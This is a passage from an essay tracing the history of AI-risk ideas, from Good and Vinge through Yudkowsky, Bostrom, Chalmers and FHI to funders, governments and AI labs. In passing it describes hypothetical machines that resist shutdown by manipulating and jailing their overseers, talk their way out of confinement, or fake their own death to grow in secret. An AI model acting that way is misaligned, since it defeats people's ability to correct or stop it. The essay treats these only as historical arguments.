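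Some of these early statements are very specific. In 1970, Good explained why we might not be able to switch off an ultraintelligent machine. It could recommend well-paid older men as its operators, since they wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, and have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

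*AI Risk & Opportunity* includes earlier versions of several arguments that readers now associate with Bostrom or Chalmers. Good suggested in 1982 that we might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, which resembles Bostrom's indirect normativity. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that we need intelligent machines to protect us from viruses and asteroids, even though the machines threaten us too. Bostrom made a similar case in 2002. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that confining a superintelligence wouldn't work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its guards would find "helpful advice" that set it free. Chalmers gave much the same warning in 2010. These similarities don't show that the philosophers borrowed the arguments. Most of the early statements are only a paragraph or two long,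 and the philosophers could easily have had the same ideas independently.

Yudkowsky wasn't the first to state the problem of giving a machine the right goal, though he often gets credit for it. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", machines ordered to protect people from harm interfere in everything they do and lobotomize anyone who resists. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, worried in 1984 that we would have trouble expressing our true desires to a machine, according to *History of AI Risk Thought*. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) added a book-length attempt to design a mind that would have and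 keep benevolent goals.

Bostrom's neutral name for a single dominant power, "singleton", also let him treat as a possible remedy an outcome that an earlier writer had warned about. In 1966 Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, a novel about an arms race between superpowers that ends with a computer in control of the planet. The same year a writer named Cade warned that nations guided by superior machines would dominate the others, until the whole Earth fell under "a dictatorship of an unparalleled type". Bostrom's term covers a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship, and *What is a Singleton?* discusses problems that a singleton might solve, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space.

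### Who thought of the paperclips

It is hard to establish who invented even a single example, such as the paperclip maximizer, which many people credit to Bostrom. On 11 March 2003, in a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He did so in passing and didn't present the idea as new. Bostrom used the example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August that year, and put the paper on his website by 5 August.

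That gives Yudkowsky a lead of nearly five months, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, possibly before March. In it he cites two works by Yudkowsky but credits nobody with the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier, fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody is known to have done so. Editors of LessWrong's page on the *paperclip maximizer* have at various times credited Bostrom, conversations between the two men, and Yudkowsky.

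The two also use the example to make different points. In Bostrom's version, programmers give their machine a foolish goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a machine that ended up with a goal its makers never intended and that looks random to us. They may have thought of the example independently, or one may have borrowed it and changed its point. On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky mentioned it first and Bostrom wrote the best-known version.

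### What FHI says it invented

Sandberg makes the boldest claim for the philosophers in his retrospective on FHI. He writes that many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have since become almost commonplace, and he names twelve of them. At least five are older than the institute or came to it from outside:

- **Existential risks.** Bostrom sent the Extropians a link to "a presentable version" of his paper on 12 May 2001, when he was at Yale, and published it in 2002. FHI opened in 2005.
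- **Singletons.** Sandberg cites Bostrom's 2006 paper, but Bostrom (1998) had defined the word on the Extropians list, as a power that faces no external competition. Even there he was repeating an earlier definition of his own.
- **Astronomical waste.** Bostrom's paper came out in 2003, and Sandberg himself describes it as "pre-FHI" in another chapter.
- **Differential technological development**, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg's own footnote traces it to Bostrom's 2002 paper.
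- **Exploratory engineering**, which uses known physics to describe machines nobody can build yet. Drexler had been doing this since the 1980s and joined FHI in 2011.

It is doubtful whether FHI should get credit for the idea of whole brain emulation. Robin Hanson was writing about the social effects of emulated people in 1994, though FHI's 2007 workshop and 2008 technical roadmap did a lot to turn emulation into a research topic. Some other concepts do date from FHI's years, including the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act for everybody.

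So the claim is wrong about the institute but much more accurate about Bostrom, who had introduced four of the five before the institute existed. Elsewhere Sandberg makes more modest claims, which are much easier to defend. He says that people had thought about human extinction before and that FHI pioneered its systematic study. He says that FHI "formalized" discussions already going on among people interested in AI safety, such as those about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He also says that on many topics FHI's outside associates did most of the work of building the field.

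The concept of existential risk is the philosophers' best claim to an original idea. Warnings of extinction were common before Bostrom's 2002 paper. In one of the most famous, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein declared in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Other works had surveyed many kinds of disaster, such as Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) and Leslie's 1996 book. But Beard and Torres, who are critical of much of Bostrom's outlook, date the unified field from his paper because he treated the risks as one subject and counted lost potential as well as extinction.

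### Bringing outside ideas into the university

Chalmers's 2010 paper is the clearest case of a philosopher giving academic standing to other people's ideas. He had been interested in the subject since he was a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, and the 2009 Singularity Summit drew him back to it. In a footnote, he admits that his main themes weren't new and says he wanted to test and perhaps strengthen their foundations, and "to help bring these themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists".

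In another footnote, about giving AI systems good values, he sends readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for "a far more extensive treatment" of most of the issues in his section. A leading philosopher was thus referring readers of an academic journal to a web document by a self-taught writer with no university post. The philosopher also thanks Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, for comments on the paper.

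Chalmers's paper brought old ideas to a broader public. It also showed critics which premises they would have to deny, which neither Good nor the Extropians had done. One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline compared the paper to the film *The Terminator*, which had also popularized old ideas, but the comparison is unfair because it leaves out Chalmers's second contribution.

FHI did similar work over a longer period. Sandberg quotes an unnamed member who thought that others could copy the institute partly because it had provided an "existence proof of organization", a stock of ideas and results, and "legitimization". Sandberg writes that many of its topics had once "elicited sneers of derision". In the early years, FHI's researchers felt strong pressure to write recognizably academic papers. With three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005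 and July 2007, though much of that work was about other subjects. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. Later, when AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences.

The transhumanists, however, had built on the work of eminent academics. The ideas of Turing, von Neumann and Good reached the Extropians through books, articles and science fiction. Vinge gave the original version of *Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Many of the ideas therefore began with respected people, survived largely among amateurs and then returned to the universities. Few colleagues took up Good's 1965 article despite his standing, whereas Chalmers had a journal that published replies to him, and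 Bostrom had an institute that could pay people to continue the discussion.

### An argument by email

Bostrom was both a philosopher and a transhumanist, so the contrast between the two groups doesn't apply to him. He was working out the ideas in public, in emails to the Extropians, before he had a doctorate.

In December 1998, Bostrom, then 25, and Yudkowsky, then 19, argued about whether a superintelligence would be morally good. Yudkowsky (1998) thought that if something really is the moral thing to do, a superintelligence will work that out, so people shouldn't impose their own "moral guesses" on it. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", because a machine might know what was right and not be motivated to do it. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives and link them to a high value on human survival.

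Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" because people might get the values wrong. He imagined a machine with too rigid a definition of "human", which would keep people alive for billions of years but forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He would have preferred a quick death to this existence, in which people would go on screaming after they had gone mad.

In an exchange of emails, Bostrom essentially stated the orthogonality thesis, fourteen years before he published it under that name. Yudkowsky described what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, in which a kind-sounding goal has monstrous results. Each man raised his idea as an objection to the other, and both ideas are main parts of the argument in *Superintelligence*.

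The next day Bostrom (1998) answered that a superintelligence could figure out what our moral terms mean and how we intended to apply them. This looks like an early step towards his later proposal that the machine should work out what we would want on reflection. By February he and Yudkowsky were debating whether such a machine would have goals at all. Yudkowsky (1999) said he could write an AI that started without any, and that goal systems were an accident of how human minds work. Bostrom (1999) thought intelligent behaviour meant smart, purposeful action.

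By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about how to design a benevolent goal system, so he had moved a long way towards Bostrom's position. The emails don't show whether Bostrom persuaded him. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, which covers *Creating Friendly AI*.

This complicates Beard and Torres's remark that Bostrom was "echoing ideas from Yudkowsky" in 2002, when he wrote about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. They may be right about the example, because Bostrom explains it as a confusion between a "subgoal" and a "supergoal", terms Yudkowsky uses throughout *Creating Friendly AI*. However, a standard AI textbook credits a similar story to Minsky, who was also one of the Extropians. And Bostrom held the now-standard view, that intelligence would not necessarily make a machine good, before Yudkowsky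 did. Yudkowsky also adopted the word "singleton" from Bostrom, within three months of Bostrom's message defining it.

Bostrom stayed active in the transhumanist movement after he got academic posts. The title page of his *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) lists his position at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the World Transhumanist Association as publisher. He first presented "Existential Risks" at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology, and planned to present it again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The field's founding paper therefore had little academic audience at first, although an academic wrote it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Bostrom later wrote with Yudkowsky, lists both their institutes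 under the title.

Bostrom also wanted philosophy to change. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he proposed "a new type of philosophy, a philosophy whose aim is prediction". Work on machine intelligence was part of philosophy as he conceived it.

Bostrom was himself one of the transhumanists who originated these ideas. Chalmers came to the discussion late and from outside the movement. Ord and MacAskill came later still, and contributed mainly to the moral case and the estimates of risk.

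### Waves or gradual growth

Beard and Torres divide the history into a prehistory and three waves. The prehistory covers novelists, and scientists who worried about nuclear war, pollution and population growth. In the first wave, from 2002, transhumanists sorted risks by cause and looked for ways to stop each one. In the second, after 2009, effective altruists used expected value to compare charitable causes and brought in a great deal of money.

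Researchers in the most recent wave study how disasters emerge from complex systems, and what makes societies vulnerable as well as the hazards they face. They draw on more fields than earlier researchers did, and on more than one ethical outlook. In an early example, a 2014 paper, the risk researcher Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, limits beyond which damage to the environment becomes dangerous. For AI, this approach has drawn attention to medium-term risks as well as the control problem.

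Beard and Torres warn that their waves aren't cohesive groups and that none replaced the one before. Many researchers moved between them without noticing much change. Still, their history has a founding paper and a founder. Muehlhauser, by contrast, says the ideas grew and changed over many decades as people passed them on, rather than appearing "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men".

Muehlhauser is more convincing about who stated the ideas, while Beard and Torres are more convincing about who named them and turned them into a field. Muehlhauser's list stops in 1993, so it doesn't cover what Bostrom or Chalmers added.

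It also makes the past look more modern than it was. Muehlhauser describes Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, about a program that fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret, as a story of "convergent instrumental subgoals" and a "treacherous turn". Those are Bostrom's terms, from at least 35 years later, and readers in 1977 presumably read the book as a thriller. Another reader complained that the list left out everyone who was sceptical. Muehlhauser asked for examples of critics before 1993 and got none. The reader answered that people seldom criticize an idea before it becomes popular. That seems right, but it means the written record can't show how many people heard these ideas and dismissed them.

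### Missing emails and interested historians

The public record is missing the first five years of the Extropian email list, the period that matters most for tracing who originated the ideas. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* appeared in 1988 in 50 copies, and the email list followed in 1991. In July 1996 Max More, the magazine's co-founder, told subscribers in a message introducing *The Extropian Principles* that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in the archive.

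List member Harvey Newstrom explained in 1999 that the early list had been open only to people who paid, that members weren't allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Muehlhauser thought the early messages were unavailable because subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, but when a reader found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, he said he had probably got the year wrong.

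The surviving archive is still very large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people, and its makers later extended it to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, describes being constantly surprised at how much of today's discussion of AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. Some of that discussion may well be older, since the archive starts in 1996, so a date taken from it shows only that someone had the idea by then.

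Most of the historians also had a stake in the history they were telling. Sandberg worked at FHI, and Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute. Beard, whose history ends with the systems approach, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the places where that approach took hold. Torres had turned against longtermism. The four accounts are not independent of one another, and the LessWrong community's own *History of AI Risk Thought* largely summarizes Muehlhauser. Dated emails and published papers are better evidence than any of these accounts.

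### Without the philosophers

People would almost certainly have worried about superintelligent machines even if Bostrom had written only about observation selection effects and Chalmers only about consciousness. By 1970, writers had already published the ideas that machines could take over, that an intelligence explosion could occur, that an off switch would be useless, and that a single power could become dominant. By 2000 Yudkowsky had an institute, and within a few years it was working on the goals of superintelligent machines without help from any university.

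People also seem to have reached some of these ideas independently. Cade and Jones published similar predictions in the same year, and Chalmers was interested in the subject as a student before he knew it had a name. It is less clear whether Good arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion independently, because von Neumann came close to describing one ten years earlier and Good may have been building on his work.

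Publishing the ideas wasn't enough to get them widely discussed, though. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the dangers and safeguards by 1980, but they hadn't. The first organization anything like the one he proposed opened in 2000, and its original purpose was to bring such machines about sooner. The thirty years of near silence that followed a distinguished statistician's warning are the best evidence that the philosophers' institutes, journals and books made a difference.

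Progress in computing would also have led more people to take the risk seriously. In 1970 computers could do little that looked intelligent, so it was easy to treat Good's worries as science fiction. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, machine learning was improving quickly. Some of the attention the book received would have gone to someone else's warning if Bostrom hadn't written it.

It is hard to say who reached these ideas independently. The obvious candidates are AI researchers, but few of those who spoke up after 2005 did so in isolation. Omohundro had a background in computing, yet on his site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he estimated how much computing power a future AI might have by using Drexler's designs for a tabletop factory, which would weigh about a kilogram and could copy itself in about an hour. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who later became one of the best-known academics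 working on the control of AI, gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He gave technical reasons of his own, such as the ability of digital systems to share instantly what each has learned, but by then Bostrom's book had been famous for nine years. Turing, Wiener and Good were undoubtedly independent, but they wrote long before anyone could do anything about the risk.

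Without the philosophers, I think concern would most likely have spread among AI researchers several years later than it did, once their own systems began to surprise them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* provides no basis for estimating that delay. The researchers would probably have described the danger much as Wiener did, as an engineering problem about machines that do what we tell them instead of what we want. The astronomer Martin Rees published a survey of threats to civilization in 2003, so AI might still have been listed with engineered viruses and nuclear war. It is much less likely that anyone would have defined the list by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, or ranked its entries by the number of people who might one day live beyond Earth.

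## How the ideas reached funders, laboratories and governments

### Who paid for FHI

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in computing and then taken to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million. Ough calls it the largest gift in the university's history up to then. A small part of it covered FHI's first three years. Sandberg gives these amounts for the institute's main sources of income:

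| When | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
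| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors together gave about £4.2 million over eleven years. In 2018 alone, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave more than three times as much, the largest sum anyone had ever given the Faculty of Philosophy.

Early funding was often tied to particular projects. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin paid for research into whether insurers that rely on the same risk models might fail together. Someone at FHI complained on LessWrong that without unrestricted funds the institute had to chase academic grants, and so do work that its researchers thought less important.

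Open Philanthropy attached few conditions, because it already shared FHI's view of what mattered. Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had argued for the overwhelming importance of the far future, worked at FHI before he joined the foundation, and Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI at the foundation. Philosophers from the same circle worked on both sides of the grant, so its size is little evidence that anyone else was convinced. The European Research Council had no such ties, so its €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty is better evidence that outsiders valued the work.

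Depending on a few rich sympathizers was also risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving money to longtermist projects through a new fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised. FHI by then shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Ough describes a summer when every other person there seemed to be travelling to or from Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few who held back. That autumn Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed, his customers learned that he had defrauded them, and the scandal damaged the reputations of people who had been close to him.

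### What Oxford gave and what it cost

Bostrom probably wouldn't have got Martin's money without a post at Oxford. He heard about the planned gift from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and made his case to the university's development office. The Oxford name also helped him recruit. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough quotes Bostrom on a Yale law graduate who could have joined one of Manhattan's best firms but started at FHI as an unpaid intern, changing the paper in the coffee machine. Martin's school encouraged its institutes to take their research to governments and helped pay for this.

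In return, FHI had to hire and spend by the university's rules. Members of the faculty from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, which favoured candidates with conventional academic records, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from outside philosophy. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

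Administrative obstacles did more harm when speed mattered. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a forecasting project that had 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave, and a donor offered the money. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, so the project was never expanded.

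FHI grew from Bostrom and three other researchers to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Then the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. A large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because of the freeze and, before it, the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments.

The faculty had grievances too. FHI had outgrown the department that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. It annoyed the university by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. A copy reached the faculty. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". Niel Bowerman, a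 former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers at Oxford valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world".

Most of the detail comes from former FHI staff, because Oxford gave Ough only a short general statement. The magazine that first published his account also receives money from Open Philanthropy. Still, both sides describe much the same mismatch. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it.

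Senior staff had discussed moving to the physics department, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but they valued the university's name and stayed. The governance team left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has done well since. The Oxford name probably helped most when other academics laughed at the subject. By 2021 people who worked on AI risk had their own donors, journals and famous supporters, and could manage without it.

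### Superintelligence among the technology leaders

Much of that support came within about a year of *Superintelligence*. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) includes a chronology that begins before the book. In April 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article warning that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". In May, Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others launched the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Bostrom's book came out in July.

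Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and in October he said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Bill Gates said that he was worried about superintelligence and agreed with "Elon Musk and some others". He also praised the book publicly. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject early in 2015. He and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December.

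The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where people from FHI met leading AI researchers. The institute then published an open letter, signed by many AI experts, that called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely. An attached document discussed systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, and said few researchers would confidently call the chance of building them negligible. This was much milder than Bostrom's argument that catastrophe is the default outcome, which is presumably one reason so many experts signed.

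Musk, who had read Bostrom's book, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that month for research on keeping AI beneficial. Part of the money went to Bostrom's colleagues at FHI, who received $1.8 million from the institute's first round of grants. In October Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

Musk and Altman both recommended the book by name at the time, unprompted, and within eighteen months both had put money or work into the problem. This is unusually direct evidence of a book's influence, but the book doesn't account for all of these developments. Hawking and the others had published before it appeared, and machine learning was advancing fast enough to worry people who had never heard of FHI.

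### The route that bypassed the universities

The same ideas had been reaching investors for years without help from Oxford. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the yearly Singularity Summit with the support of Yudkowsky's institute. Investors and engineers could hear about superintelligence there from people who expected it within their lifetimes, some of whom were looking for funding.

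Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, when he had just founded DeepMind. The talk is weak evidence that FHI influenced the company, because Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of its founders, had both spoken at the Singularity Summit the previous August. Legg had finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who later wrote one of the replies to Chalmers. Legg has traced his interest in when human-level AI would arrive to a book by Kurzweil.

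Thiel and Tallinn were both early investors in DeepMind. Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's writing first made him take the risk from AI seriously. In a correction to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he says he took no part in the company's first round. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. Investors of this kind could provide the funding a company needs to start, which a philosophy department could not.

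Altman's statements support both routes. In 2015 he praised Bostrom's book, and in a February 2023 tweet he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should be building such systems, by saying that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to speed them up. But Altman had no obvious reason to invent the part about OpenAI.

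The best evidence of how the ideas reached Anthropic is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others wrote before Amodei and Olah co-founded the company. It set out five research problems that engineers could start on at once, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its goal doesn't mention vases. In the introduction they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion, and say that one can study accidents productively without them. They had clearly read Bostrom, or at least knew his argument, and thought they would make more progress by leaving most of it out.

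### From FHI to companies and ministries

Researchers also spread the ideas. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI and later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. According to Ough, every major language model now depends on this method. Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars built a test of whether models answer truthfully, and developers still use it.

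Researchers who worked at FHI didn't necessarily get their ideas there. Leike, like Legg, had done his doctorate under Hutter, and machine-learning researchers who already cared about AI risk had few other places to work in the mid-2010s. FHI may have mattered most as a place where such people could meet and earn a salary.

FHI and the companies also worked together directly. In 2017 the institute held a workshop on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the report that followed in 2018, as did Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board.

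FHI's researchers reached the British government early. Beckstead and Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk from new technologies for the 2014 annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. Sandberg names eight people from FHI who were invited to present to Parliament. In 2021 Ord, Jade Leung of FHI's governance team and others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Leung later became chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' most capable models.

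Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly in September 2021, taking up the comparison in *The Precipice* between humanity and an adolescent with dangerous new powers and little foresight. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord had ranked far below AI as an existential risk. The quotation shows that Johnson or a speechwriter had come across Ord's book, but not that the government had accepted his ranking of the risks.

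Ord had more influence on documents he helped to write. He contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report and advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In these cases we know that a philosopher put the term "existential risk" into the text, but we don't know how many officials changed their plans as a result.

### The sentence of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and to show how many shared it. Its staff checked signatures by email or in person.

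Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, head the list, followed by Hassabis, Altman and other scientists and executives. Besides Bostrom, Chalmers, Ord and MacAskill, the Center for AI Safety's longer list includes Peter Singer, whose argument about the drowning child had moved Ord, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Railton. Chalmers, Dennett, Railton and Singer are far down the list, below several members of the House of Lords. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at Edinburgh, appears much higher, among the "AI Scientists". Fifteen years earlier FHI had lent Yudkowsky academic respectability, but by 2023 computer scientists were making the subject respectable, with philosophers as additional signatories.

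A signature on the statement is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it seems. Dennett, who signed, had suggested in 2015 that the singularity was an urban legend, and thought the likelier danger was that people would hand decisions to machines that weren't clever enough to make them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who also signed, later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". The statement doesn't mention superintelligence, future generations or lost potential. It groups AI with other threats to everyone, as Bostrom had, but omits almost everything he had said about why extinction would be so bad.

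This made the sentence useful to politicians. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in full in a speech that October, the week before the country hosted an international summit on AI safety. He also spoke of losing control of a "super intelligence", though he said people needn't lose sleep over it yet.

### Tracing an idea to Beijing

Three years later the same worry appeared in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. On 16 November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In this essay, 青原 (2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival, according to the essay.

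According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. But the editors seem to have been content with the warning, since they kept it word for word in a shorter version they ran eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

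The passage contains three steps of the argument that Good began and Bostrom completed: an intelligence explosion, goals that differ from ours and a threat to survival. This does not show that the philosophers had influenced Beijing, because the passage gives no source for the idea, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, usually translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The idea could also have arrived more directly, through Chinese scientists and engineers. Several Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Chinese engineers read the same papers as American engineers.

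The warning appears in a very different context from the Oxford philosophers' arguments. It comes at the end of a list of cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries and criticizes the concentration of 87% of large AI models in a few developed countries. The warning does not depend on longtermism or on the number of people who might live in the distant future.

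Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we can also show how the words reached the people using them. Citation counts have their own problems, though they look more objective. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. They describe AI safety as originating with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and say that *Concrete Problems* turned those concerns into a technical programme. For example, they connect its problem of negative side effects with Bostrom's paperclips.

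That history is plausible, but it comes from their introduction to the field, and their data don't test it. They measured co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received a work. *Concrete Problems*, for example, would add one to Bostrom's citation count, though it mentions him mainly to explain why it takes a different approach.

Testimony is more credible when it is specific, prompt and somewhat inconvenient to the person giving it. Altman's praise of *Superintelligence* in 2015 was specific and prompt. FHI's claims about its influence are specific, but they come from people with an interest in the institute being remembered well. By these standards, there is strong evidence that Bostrom's book helped to interest a few very rich people in AI risk, and that Ord and his colleagues got existential risk into British and UN documents.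 There is much weaker evidence that engineers at AI companies learned from philosophers how to make models safer.

### Philosophers inside AI companies

In 2014 Bostrom wrote of "philosophy with a deadline" because he thought people would have to settle some old questions about values before machines became powerful enough to act on the answers. Semafor's *ai revolution boosts work for philosophers* cites the phrase in a report on employers' demand for philosophers. Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, lists philosophers at AI companies and related nonprofits. Its *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names five at Google DeepMind and five at Anthropic, including Harvey Lederman, who announced in July that he was joining. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names another at DeepMind, Henry Shevlin.

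The best known of the philosophers working at AI laboratories is Amanda Askell of Anthropic. Her doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value, which Bostrom had pioneered as a subject. She is the main author of what Anthropic calls a constitution, a long document describing the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. Carlsmith, who is now at Anthropic, also worked on it. The constitution loosely resembles the "motivation selection" that Bostrom discussed, except that Anthropic can train a model on it, see how the model behaves and revise the document.

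Others study whether AI systems could have interests of their own. Robert Long led FHI's programme on digital minds, then worked at the Center for AI Safety, and now runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that investigates whether AI systems have any well-being to protect. Patrick Butlin, who wrote a report with Long and others on how to test AI for consciousness, also works at Eleos. In the comments below the list, Chalmers adds that the philosopher Geoff Keeling works on AI welfare at Google.

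Some of the jobs are more modest. Samuel Elgin, who consults for AI companies, describes in another comment how he gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its answer and writes up how well it reasoned. He does this without knowing anything about the programming. The demand for philosophers did not begin with existential risk. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, recalls working as an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write down human common sense in formal logic. He says the company valued the ability to express statements and chains of reasoning in that logic.

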